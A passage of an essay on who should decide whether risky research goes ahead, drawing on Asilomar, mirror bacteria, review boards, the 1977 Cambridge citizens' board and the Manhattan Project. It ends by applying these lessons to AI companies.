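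These scientists understood the experiments as well as anyone and were as eager to do them. Self-interest could explain their vote to resume, but not the pause or the rules. If they misjudged the danger, they seem to have overestimated it. Berg (1995), looking back after 20 years, wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

Restraint was probably easier because the pause also stopped everyone's competitors, so a scientist who complied did not fall behind. It also gave biologists a chance to write the rules before anyone else did. Hurlbut (2025) notes in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's admirers present it as a way of avoiding both the dangers of a technology and the public's reaction to them. A profession that wants to prevent outside regulation has an interest in looking careful, and sometimes the easiest way to do that is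 to take real precautions.

The guidelines applied to scientists with NIH grants. Companies had no such grants, and Congress never passed a law to cover them. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that commercial work soon made up at least 95% of the technique's use. An agreement among academics therefore did not cover nearly all of the later work.

### What the conference left off its agenda

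In his opening remarks at Asilomar, the biologist David Baltimore said that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One of the conference's working groups had asked for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. According to Cobb, the organisers left this request out of the draft statement and resisted attempts to restore it. Berg instead offered a vaguer sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available. The Soviet Union had already started a programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA.

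Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that an international treaty against biological weapons took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union continued its weapons programme despite the treaty, so another paragraph from a four-day meeting of biologists would probably not have stopped it.

The guest list is harder to defend. Cobb thinks it was largely Berg's personal choice. It did not include Matthew Meselson, a leading molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter saying that nobody should make these decisions without the public. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said that most people at the conference read it and threw it away. The group was partly to blame for its own absence,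 since one member said that sending a single left-winger to such a large meeting would have been "a set-up".

Members of the public had wider questions too. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a letter that Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, sent to Berg shortly before the conference, reminding him that prominent scientists had been urging the public to discuss the moral and political side of genetic engineering. The participants at Asilomar mostly discussed how to do the experiments safely, a question they were well equipped to answer. They had no special authority on whether anyone should do the experiments or who should control the results.

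Hurlbut argues that self-regulation of this kind protected scientists' freedom for a while but eventually bred distrust. This is hard to test, because people have had many other reasons to lose trust in science. The Asilomar solution also has a practical limit, because it depends on keeping the organism indoors. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argues that the 1975 approach worked because of containment and cannot be transferred to editing human embryos. At a 50th anniversary meeting in 2025, scientists discussed bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks. John Marken, a researcher at Caltech, told Connecticut Public (2025) that this runs counter to what people meant by containment 50 years ago.

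### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses almost only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite form of each molecule. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses that prey on bacteria, so a mirror bacterium might escape both.

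In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, and published a 299-page report setting out the evidence. Several of them had seen creating one as a long-term goal but changed their minds because of their own analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

This is good evidence that scientists can reach a conclusion they would rather avoid. But giving up mirror life was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. The group thought it was at least a decade away, so nobody abandoned a nearly finished experiment. Researchers can also keep making individual mirror molecules, which may lead to drugs that last longer in the body. Berg had similarly kept the experiment he cared about most.

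Some scientists are less worried, or at least less sure of the danger. British scientific advisers have pointed out that a reversed structure could hide a bacterium from the immune system but could also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report. RAND, an American research organisation, expects some scientists may try to build a mirror cell anyway, because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk. Its 2026 strategy, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises, says some laboratories have stated this as a goal. However, John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that almost everyone agreed mirror life was a very bad idea, and Focus.ua's *"Дзеркальне життя" — дуже погана ідея* adds that scientists know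 of no group actively trying to make it.

A risky experiment may go ahead even if almost everyone decides against it. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each make a mirror bacterium, and that making one would be a disaster, but each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently and act on their own conclusions, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. The most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for the other 19. RAND adds that containment may become impossible once the first experiment succeeds, so nobody could learn from the mistake and write better rules.

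By autumn 2026 the argument had spread beyond the scientists who started it. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers had warned that mirror cells could be catastrophic in some scenarios, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss them. The main proposals were that governments should refuse to fund mirror organisms and that suppliers should screen orders for synthetic DNA and other unusual components. A scientist who disagreed with her peers would find these measures harder to ignore than a letter in *Science*, because making a mirror bacterium would take a great deal of money and specialised material.

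### From the doctor's conscience to the review board

Medicine stopped leaving such decisions to individual researchers after a series of scandals. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published a paper describing 22 studies in which researchers had endangered patients, many of whom did not know they were in an experiment. Beecher doubted that consent alone could prevent this, because patients will agree to almost anything their doctor suggests. He thought an intelligent, conscientious and compassionate investigator was a more reliable safeguard.

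This remedy fits badly with his evidence. The doctors in his examples worked at respected institutions, and most of them presumably considered themselves conscientious.

The Tuskegee study discredited trust in the investigator. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis but did not treat them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The researchers published results in medical journals for decades, so their colleagues could have objected, but too few did. The study ended only after a journalist reported it. Two years later, Congress passed a law requiring review boards for much government-funded medical research.

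Barke (2005) reports in *Balancing Uncertain Risks and Benefits in Human Subjects Research* that the United States has more than 6,000 institutional review boards, mostly in hospitals and universities. Their members include scientists, nonscientists and people from outside the institution. A board must decide whether a study's risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge, and it can stop the study or demand changes.

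Federal rules bar a board member with a conflicting interest from taking part in a study's review, except to give information the board asks for. This is a sensible answer to Vermeule's complaint that impartial judges know too little, because the interested expert can still explain the experiment without voting on it.

The rule does not address the institution's own interests. In 2010 the federal government spent more than $16.5 billion on outside research involving people (American Association of University Professors, *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects*, 2013), and a university whose board keeps refusing studies will get less of that money. But a university that breaks the rules can lose permission for all its federally funded research. The university therefore has an interest both in approving studies and in following the rules, and its board can serve both interests by approving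 most studies while insisting on many small changes.

Barke cites figures that suggest some review boards gave proposals little attention. A 1998 report found that 491 boards had carried out about 284,000 reviews in a year, or nearly 580 each. Some boards discussed fewer than 5% of proposals in detail. Boards rejected few proposals outright, but one study found that they approved fewer than a fifth as submitted. And 37% of boards had at some point suspended or ended a study they had approved, so their review was not just a formality.

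Researchers also complain that different boards interpret the same rules differently, partly because the rules are vague. A study counts as "minimal risk" if its dangers are no greater than those of daily life, but the regulations leave it unclear whether this means the daily life of a healthy person or of the people in the study. A board that uses a soldier's daily life as the standard will accept more risk than a board that uses an office worker's. Members' backgrounds also affect their decisions. Barke reports that members with medical experience tend to exaggerate psychological and social risks and play down medical ones, while social scientists are less likely to see serious risks in behavioural research. Both groups seem to worry less about the kind of risk they are used to.

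If two boards give opposite verdicts on the same study, either at least one has made a mistake or they have different values. Boards can still be useful, since a lone investigator would also be inconsistent and would favour her own study. But a researcher who can choose her board can exploit these disagreements. If each board independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study, a researcher who can try three boards has about a 49% chance of getting approval from at least one.

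A bigger problem for dangerous science is that American rules tell the boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. If a team wants to give volunteers a harmless injection to learn how a toxin could evade the immune system, the board should ask whether the injection could hurt the volunteers, but not whether the results would help someone make a weapon. The boards have no reason to see experiments on ferrets or computer chips, because these have no human volunteers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observes that many AI projects escape ethics review for this reason.

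Studies that boards approve can still endanger people who never consented to take part. *Reflections on the Ethics of Social Experimentation* (2015) discusses field experiments that leave some people better off and others worse off in the places where researchers run them, and argues that formal approval does not settle whether they are ethical. The boards protect volunteers, a need that Tuskegee made clear. Separate bodies now have to review altered viruses, and separate evaluators have to assess AI models, because the people most at risk from those are not volunteers.

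### Nine residents of Cambridge

In early 1976 Harvard placed a small notice in a local paper in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about a meeting on renovating some laboratories. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, although Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory for research on it. Some Harvard biologists opposed the plan, and scientists who shared their worries invited a city councillor to hear the argument. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, then learned of the dispute from a newspaper story.

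Vellucci held two hearings that summer. After the second, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a board of scientists because they disagreed with one another, and most who understood the subject had already made up their minds. He also mentioned the problem of scientists with a "self interest in experimentation" controlling it. So he appointed residents, including a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor,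 a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor.

The board was not quite as neutral as Sullivan suggested. Scheffler notes that one member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was aligned with Science for the People. But nobody on the board had a recombinant DNA experiment to protect. In its report, the board said its membership was so broad that the worry about universities losing funds or researchers had never affected its deliberations.

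The members began with little knowledge of the subject, and none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. The Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The members unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH. The Press' *One city's concern* (1977) reported the board's view that nobody properly knew the risks or the advantages.

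The council turned nearly all of the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies, and added several requirements:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff.
- Its own biohazard committee had to include a technician and at least one outsider whom the city approved.
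- Scientists had to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to detect whether organisms were escaping in laboratory workers' intestines, and to report any unusual illness.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed more than P3 containment.

A violation could cost $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

The residents ended up close to the scientists' own rules, but they said much more about who would check on the scientists. The Asilomar organisers had attached only an outline of how someone might monitor laboratories, while Cambridge created a committee with the power to visit them. In their rules, the residents also paid more attention to technicians and cleaners, who would probably be the first to catch an infection.

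The residents did share one of Asilomar's faults, a narrow agenda. The city had asked them only about public health, so they declared the philosophical questions about genetic engineering beyond their remit.

### The argument from bearing the risk

A good verdict in Cambridge is some evidence that residents are competent. Another argument for letting them decide is that they have a right to, and that argument would hold even if they judged slightly worse than scientists.

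The argument starts from the idea that people's safety is theirs to risk. If an experiment could infect the neighbours, a researcher who goes ahead is making a decision about their bodies. Knowing biology isn't enough to decide how much danger a better medicine is worth to them, because that depends on what they care about. The researcher's willingness to take the risk can't substitute for theirs either, because she also has a career to gain, as Park and Thacher (1977) pointed out in *Dealing With Experts*. So the neighbours should decide, or at least choose who decides for them.

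The right has to be to an equal say in a common decision, which the losers may still dislike. It can't be a veto for each neighbour, because if everyone alive had a veto and only one person in a million used it, about 8,000 people would block every project on Earth.

Zeynep Pamuk, who studies democracy and expertise at Oxford, defends a version of this view in Undark's *Risky Science and Public Consent*. She wants everyone affected to help decide whether risky research goes ahead, and she thinks a ban should be an option. One of her proposals is a science court, in which experts who disagree would argue before a jury of randomly chosen citizens. She prefers this to a ballot measure because voters often first see the question at the polling station.

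Her opponent in that discussion, the legal scholar Alta Charo, thinks the public should say how much it values a benefit and how much risk it will tolerate, then leave the rest to technical experts. Their positions are closer than they first appear, since the public would still set the limit under Charo's proposal. But experts' values also affect their estimates, as they did in the bird flu dispute, so the experts' work can't be separated from values as neatly as she suggests. A citizen who has set a limit of one in a million needs to be able to ask how the experts arrived at their figure, which the Cambridge residents could do but people answering an opinion survey can't.

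Charo also points out that insurers can stop a project by refusing to cover it. Insurers are unusual among possible judges because they lose money if they underestimate the danger. This incentive weakens for the largest disasters. Insurers would face no claims after human extinction, and an insurer that would go bankrupt after a bad pandemic would lose no more money if the pandemic killed a hundred million people than if it killed ten million.

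### Ignorance, delay and capture

Charo has met people who feared that a bite from a genetically engineered mosquito would turn them into mosquitoes. She worries that if such people had a vote, their misunderstandings would determine the outcome.

The worry is reasonable, but it applies mainly to people who have had no chance to learn. After the Cambridge board's 100 hours of testimony and deliberation, the Crimson reported praise for it from George Wald, who opposed the research, and from Meselson, who disagreed with him. The residents also knew things that the biologists didn't. When the company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in 1980, the board held another inquiry and found that many buildings near the site relied on wooden sewer pipes over 100 years old, which leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the drains. Residents had been asking about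 roughly the kind of accident that nevertheless happened in June 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

One successful board doesn't prove that lay review always works. In 1981, 200 residents of neighbouring Somerville met to discuss a laboratory that another company, Genetics Institute, wanted to open. The city refused a permit and seemed ready to consider banning the research altogether. Given what scientists have since learned, those residents were probably too frightened. But they had a public meeting rather than four months of evidence, and the company had told the city that earlier fears were the work of "left wing radicals" and publicity-seeking politicians. Pamuk replies to Charo that forcing a project on frightened people will make them trust scientists less. People can also have the right to refuse a danger even when they are mistaken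 about it, like the valley town that rejected the geologist's well.

Delay is a more serious objection, because it harms people whom the research would have helped. Seven months passed between the council's first vote and the ordinance. Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, complained afterwards that the city still forbade research that the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or in New York until their own laboratory was ready. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared that the rules would delay his work, did important experiments at Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological warfare.

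In the longer run, the rules did not drive the industry away. Biogen settled in Cambridge partly because, as one of its executives put it, "the battle" had already "been fought" there, while nobody could predict what neighbouring towns would do. By 2024, 90 communities in the area had passed their own rules, and greater Boston had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that the rules helped by making investment more predictable. They may have, but being close to Harvard and MIT surely mattered more. It is safer to conclude only that a city can regulate dangerous research without ruining it. Seven months is a short time to wait for a new research tool but a long time to wait for a drug that would save thousands of lives a month.

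The history of Cambridge gives the most support to the objection about capture, which is that the people who are supposed to control an industry end up serving it. By 1979 the city's biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce anything. Biogen wanted clear rules, so it revived the committee and then helped revise the ordinance. The company's president said the result contained "no surprises". Biogen had objected that yearly permit reviews would put its investment at risk, and the city settled for yearly inspections instead.

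Meanwhile, the city had gained its own reasons to want biotechnology companies. Factories had closed, a 1980 law limited taxes on homes, and the companies promised jobs and revenue. When Biogen asked to expand in 1982, no residents came to object. The head of Genetics Institute recalled that before a public hearing that year, Vellucci told him privately, "I'm going to roast you", but said not to worry because he wanted the company there.

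This suggests that a temporary jury is harder to capture than a permanent committee or an elected official, though it doesn't make the 1977 verdict suspect, since the companies had not yet arrived. A company has years to win over a mayor and can offer him tax revenue, but it has little to offer a nurse who will hear only one case. The side with more money and better speakers could still sway jurors. Cambridge Day says that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument as well as the data, and it is hard to tell whether the polish or the data persuaded the board. Paying for independent experts on both sides would reduce that problem.

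### Who speaks for everyone else?

While Harvard's plan was under discussion, Daniel Branton, who chaired the university's biohazards committee, asked why people were talking only about Cambridge. Visitors came to Harvard from everywhere, he said, and if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". He was trying to calm the city, but if he was right, the city had no authority to approve the experiments, because nine Cambridge residents could not accept the risk of an epidemic on behalf of people in other countries.

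A city that refuses a dangerous experiment protects its own residents and exposes nobody else to a new danger, although outsiders may have to wait longer for the benefits. Approving one, however, may expose everyone. A local vote is therefore a good way to settle whether a laboratory may connect to the sewers, but a poor way to authorise something that could spread around the world. Local refusal also can't stop scientists from doing the work elsewhere, as Gilbert did when he took his experiments to England.

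For larger risks, Pamuk would invite hundreds of randomly chosen citizens to a national convention. This would be much better than a city board, but it would have the same problem if the danger crossed the country's borders. For now, only governments can speak for whole populations, and they can agree on limits by treaty. Some of them represent their people badly, however. The Soviet weapons programme also shows that a government may sign a treaty and then break it in secret, so an agreement about dangerous research needs inspectors.

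RAND tries to follow this reasoning in its strategy for mirror bacteria. It recommends that the United States begin with the other scientific powers, especially China, and rely on openness and monitoring, because a pact only among allies could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent. Requiring such wide agreement before anyone may start makes a project easy to block. Blocking mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, since chemists can make most of the useful molecules without a living cell. But if people are dying for lack of a treatment, the same requirement could lead to many more deaths, and the people who would die have as much right to a say as those who fear the experiment.

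## Judging past decisions and making the next one

A city council can refuse a laboratory before it opens, but the frontier AI companies have been at work for years. Arguments about them therefore often begin with the past, such as whether the world should have paused AI development in 2023. People tend to treat the answer as if it also settled what to do now, but there are three separate judgements to make:

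- The contemporary verdict: what should the scientists have done, given what they knew at the time?
- The hindsight verdict: what would have been best, given what we know now?
- The next choice: what should someone do next?

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug after every available test suggests it is safe for him, but he has an allergy that no test could have detected. She acted correctly given the evidence she had, although in hindsight another drug would have been better. Neither judgment is enough for her to decide how to treat his swelling throat.

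Philosophers draw a similar line between subjective and objective obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that a person's subjective obligations depend on her beliefs or her evidence, while her objective obligations depend on all the morally relevant facts, including those she doesn't know. Judging a decision in hindsight is an attempt to determine the objective obligation, and later events can still overturn that judgment. For example, some people defend the atomic bomb by arguing that fear of nuclear retaliation has kept the peace. Nielsen calls this argument incredibly short-sighted, since nuclear weapons had existed for less than 80 years when he wrote.

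### The warning of 1939

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt. The physicist Leo Szilard had most likely drafted it, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein called a nuclear chain reaction in uranium almost certain in the near future. He was much less sure about bombs, but thought that a single one carried by boat might destroy a whole port. Such bombs might be too heavy to carry by aeroplane.

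Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, find money for their experiments and secure a supply of uranium, but he did not ask him to build a bomb. His evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. In March 1940 Einstein wrote again with stronger evidence, reporting that the German government had taken over a physics institute and was doing uranium research there in great secrecy.

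Some invented numbers show how the verdicts can differ. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would do 100 units of harm, and an American project would prevent this but do 10 units of harm itself through spending, danger and later arms races. The project is worth starting if the chance of a German bomb is above 10%. A physicist who reasonably put the chance at 30% would expect a net good of 20 units, so the contemporary verdict is in favour. Germany never built a bomb, so the hindsight verdict is that the world took on 10 units of harm for protection it didn't need.

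The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* records Einstein's later regret over the letter, which he called the greatest mistake of his life. He was judging it in hindsight, because his regret rested on Germany's failure to build a bomb, which he couldn't have known about in 1939. Asking for a contact person and some research money was a modest response to a danger as large as a German bomb.

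It is fairer to criticise the physicists for apparently not considering questions they could have asked without knowing the future. The letter does not discuss who would control such a weapon, or what should happen to it if the German threat disappeared.

### The decisions of 1945

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first atomic bomb test. Joseph Rotblat had already left the Manhattan Project, but nearly everyone else stayed.

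People on the project knew different things at the time. Rotblat had learned in 1944 that there would be no German bomb. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in constant apprehension about German work until the last day of the European war. If both accounts are accurate and we judge by what people knew at the time, we should judge someone with Rotblat's information more harshly for staying through the winter than the Chicago group.

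After Germany surrendered, the scientists all knew that their original reason for building the bomb was gone. Many had a new reason to finish it, because it might shorten the war with Japan. That could have been a good reason, but it needed its own assessment. A weapon built to deter an enemy with the same weapon can work without being used, but Japan had no atomic bomb to deter, so the plan was now to drop the bomb.

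On 1 June a government committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later the Chicago group replied with *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. America might then use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

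The Franck Report of June 1945 argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If an agreement was possible, the attack would destroy the trust it required. If no agreement was possible, an arms race would follow, and America should delay the start of that race to build up its lead. The report said other nations might need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949.

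Franck and colleagues also answered the charge that it was strange for scientists to create a weapon and then hesitate to use it. They had hurried because they feared a German bomb, and that fear gave them no reason to bomb Japanese cities. Szilard first urged the government to look into the bomb and later opposed its use, and he could consistently defend both positions.

On 16 June a panel of four leading physicists took the other side in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel advised telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. It reported that scientists disagreed about whether to demonstrate the weapon, but it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the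 political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

The disclaimer was honest, but it undermines the recommendation. The panel members were experts on the size of the explosion and the bomb's reliability. Whether a demonstration would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender was a political and military question, and the panel had just disclaimed special competence in such questions. Franck and colleagues also denied speaking with authority about policy, so their proposal deserves the same caution. But they asked that the country's highest political leaders weigh the arguments, instead of offering their own conclusion about what would end the war.

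Both groups were also trying to influence a decision that officials had largely made. The physicists had found it easier to start the project than to influence what the government did with it. In March 1945 Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again to say that Szilard was worried about the lack of contact between the scientists and the cabinet. Secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling Einstein what he wanted to discuss, and Roosevelt died before receiving the letter. Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer* reports that in July, 70 project scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before using the bomb.

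### What does "you ought to have refused" tell anyone to do?

Suppose a critic tells one of the physicists who stayed, "You ought to have refused to go on." If moral statements describe facts, this one is no more puzzling than "it rained in May 1945". But some philosophers think moral statements mainly guide action, much as commands do. The critic's statement is a problem for their view, because nobody can act in the past.

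The British philosopher R. M. Hare answered that moral judgements are universal. Someone who says that a physicist ought to have refused is committed to a principle that applies to everyone in a relevantly similar position, including the critic. The principle might be that people who join a weapons project for one reason should leave when that reason disappears. It is too late for the physicist to follow it in 1945, but he and everyone else can still use it in later decisions.

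James Franck may be an example of how Hare's answer should work, with a judgement about one weapon becoming a principle for the next. As a young man he was an officer in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield in the First World War, according to the website Portside. His friend Niels Bohr criticised him harshly, and Franck came to deeply regret his part in it. In 1945 his committee's report compared the atomic bomb with poison gas, which America had stockpiled but not used. It's impossible to tell how much his regret influenced the report.

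It is hard to decide which cases count as similar. A principle about physicists building a fission bomb during a war with Japan will never apply to anyone again. If we leave those details out, we have to choose which others matter, and someone with a stake in the answer can choose the ones that excuse her. An AI researcher might agree that the physicists should have left but say her own case is different because she isn't building a weapon. She may be right, but the principle doesn't settle whether that difference matters.

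Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher, suggested in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) that a judgement about what someone ought to do is a kind of plan. People can plan for situations they will never be in, such as being Julius Caesar at the Rubicon, the river he crossed to start a civil war. On this view, someone who says a physicist ought to have refused is planning to refuse if they are in exactly his position, with his evidence, loyalties and fears. This makes it harder to rely on hindsight, because anyone who plans for being a physicist in May 1945 has to plan without knowing what happened in August.

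The objection is that a plan nobody can carry out hardly seems to be a plan. If I plan to get up at six, I will soon find out whether I meant it, but I can never find that out about my plan for being Caesar. A defender of Gibbard can reply that this kind of planning prepares people for choices that do arise. That seems right, but people can rehearse being brave for years and still not know whether they would be.

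### Why the next choice is different

Knowing how an event turned out makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about an unfamiliar historical event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some read only the background. Others also read how the war had ended, but Fischhoff gave each group a different outcome, such as a British victory, a Gurkha victory or a stalemate. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the background.

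People rated an ending as more likely if they believed it had happened. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory a probability of about a third, while those who thought the British had won gave it more than half. Fischhoff then asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, or as they thought other students who didn't know it would answer. They still gave too high a probability to the ending they had read. Like the students in the lawsuit experiments, they were largely unaware that anything had influenced them.

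Critics of the bomb can make the same mistake. In Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities*, a physicist asks how earlier physicists could have taken part. The article cites intercepted messages indicating that Japan was preparing to surrender, and says that anybody who does the research can see whether the bombings were necessary. Historians still disagree about whether they were. The scientists at Los Alamos could not have done that research, because the intercepted messages were secret. The article's praise for Rotblat is more convincing as a judgment of a wartime choice, because he acted on what he knew in 1944.

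One remedy is to look for predictions that people wrote down beforehand. Franck and colleagues' forecast shows that the speed of the arms race was foreseeable. But it's easy to remember only the predictions that came true. The same report suggested that, without an international agreement, Americans might have to scatter their industries and move people out of the big cities, which so far they haven't had to do.

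Luck also influences how harshly we judge people. Suppose two laboratories both leave a freezer of dangerous viruses unlocked overnight, and a thief happens to break into one of them. Most people would blame that laboratory more, although both were equally careless. Bernard Williams, who invented George the chemist, and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel called this problem moral luck in the 1970s. If Germany had been a year from a bomb in 1945, people might remember Einstein's letter as the warning that saved civilisation, although he would have written the same letter on the same evidence.

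Survivors' judgments of decisions that risked extinction are especially unreliable because, as Tegmark and Bostrom argued about the colliders, nobody would have been left to judge a decision that ended in disaster.

The available options also change, so a judgment about a past decision may recommend something that is no longer possible. Einstein could have kept quiet in 1939, but by 1945 nobody could take back what physicists knew about fission. Franck and colleagues thought secrecy would protect America's lead for a few years at most. After Hiroshima, it was too late to introduce the weapon with a peaceful demonstration.

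A critic who says that Robert Oppenheimer should have walked out of Los Alamos in May 1945 loses nothing by saying so, whereas leaving would have meant giving up the most important job of his life. Having nothing to lose may help her judge the case more fairly than Oppenheimer could, but it also makes her verdict weak evidence of what she would do herself. Whether she has ever turned down a job, a grant or a promotion for a similar reason would be better evidence.

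### Portraits for people who work on AI

In 2023 Nielsen gave a short talk before a private screening of the film *Oppenheimer*, to an audience that included many people who work on AI. He suggested understanding the bomb scientists' choices from their point of view before judging them. He also warned against defending the project with reasons its members hardly considered when they joined, such as the claim that nuclear weapons were inevitable.

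He offered four sketches, which he called caricatures and which the online discussion *Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer* reproduces:

- Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall gave the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. Nielsen thinks they were probably trying to do right and risked their lives for it, but made a terrible error of judgement.
- Robert Wilson joined because he had thought hard about what Nazi Germany might do. He half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, stayed, and later regretted it. After the first test he told a jubilant Richard Feynman, "It's a terrible thing that we made".
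- Oppenheimer feared the Nazis but also wanted success. Nielsen hears self-justification in his later remarks that a scientist has to pursue such work.
- Rotblat left, although he didn't think it would affect the project.

Wilson's case may be the most useful of these for AI researchers, because many of them could end up like him without ever doing anything they thought was wrong. He had a good reason to start, and when that reason disappeared, he could stay without deciding again. An employee who joined an AI company for its safety promises may find that those promises have changed a little each year, with no single change large enough to make her resign.

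Nielsen argues that Rotblat's example refutes the idea that taking part is acceptable if refusing would change nothing, because his refusal eventually led to the Pugwash conferences and a Nobel prize. This argument relies on hindsight. Rotblat couldn't have foreseen the conferences, and if they had failed, his reasons for leaving would have been just as good.

In the online discussion, one reader concluded that if well-meant choices have consequences nobody can foresee, we can judge individuals only so far in retrospect. Another replied that the physicists had faced urgent questions, such as whether to bomb Japan or share the secret with the Soviet Union, and that the consequences weren't particularly hard to guess. The second reader thought most of the scientists guessed well enough, but those who wanted to continue told themselves that nobody could really know. The Franck Report supports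 this view, at least about the scientists in Chicago.

### Professor Procrastinate

People can also misjudge the next choice by assuming that they will behave well after making it. Philosophers discuss this problem using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith published in 1978 and which is central to Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. A student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. The professor is the best person to review it and could easily find the time. But if she agrees, she will keep putting it off and never write the review.

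The table lists her options beside those of a company that could build AI carefully but will race its competitors. The ranking for the company is an assumption that many people would dispute.

| Outcome | Professor | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Agrees and writes the review; the student gets a first-rate job | Builds AI carefully |
| Middle | Declines; someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job | Doesn't build it; others do so later or less well |
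| Worst | Agrees and never writes the review; the student gets no job | Builds AI and races |

Possibilists say the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. Actualists say she should not, because what matters is what would actually happen if she agreed. Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they add that the answer depends on which options are under consideration. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as saying that selecting the right options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to". They think she ought to decline if the choice is only between agreeing and declining, but ought to agree and write the review if the choice is between whole courses of action.

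Possibilism can recommend a first step that leads to disaster. Even if agreeing to write the review and then failing to do so would ruin the student's life, possibilists say the professor is obliged to agree. They can soften this by adding a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write the review. Actualism has the opposite fault of excusing people too easily. The professor escapes a duty to help the student merely because she is unreliable, and a less reliable professor would escape more duties.

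For AI, possibilism is the better standard for assigning blame, and actualism is better for granting permission. A company can't excuse itself by saying that it would have raced anyway, because it could have chosen not to. But just as a friend who knows the professor's habits should advise her to decline, a government deciding whether to let a company train a powerful model should consider what the company will probably do, not only what it could do.

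In practice nobody knows for certain what the professor or the company will do. *Probabilism* tries to settle the dispute by treating the future as open, which suggests working with probabilities. Suppose that building AI carefully is worth 10, not building it is worth 2 and racing is worth −20. Building is then the better choice only if the chance that the company stays careful is above about 73%, so a company that puts that chance at 50% shouldn't start.

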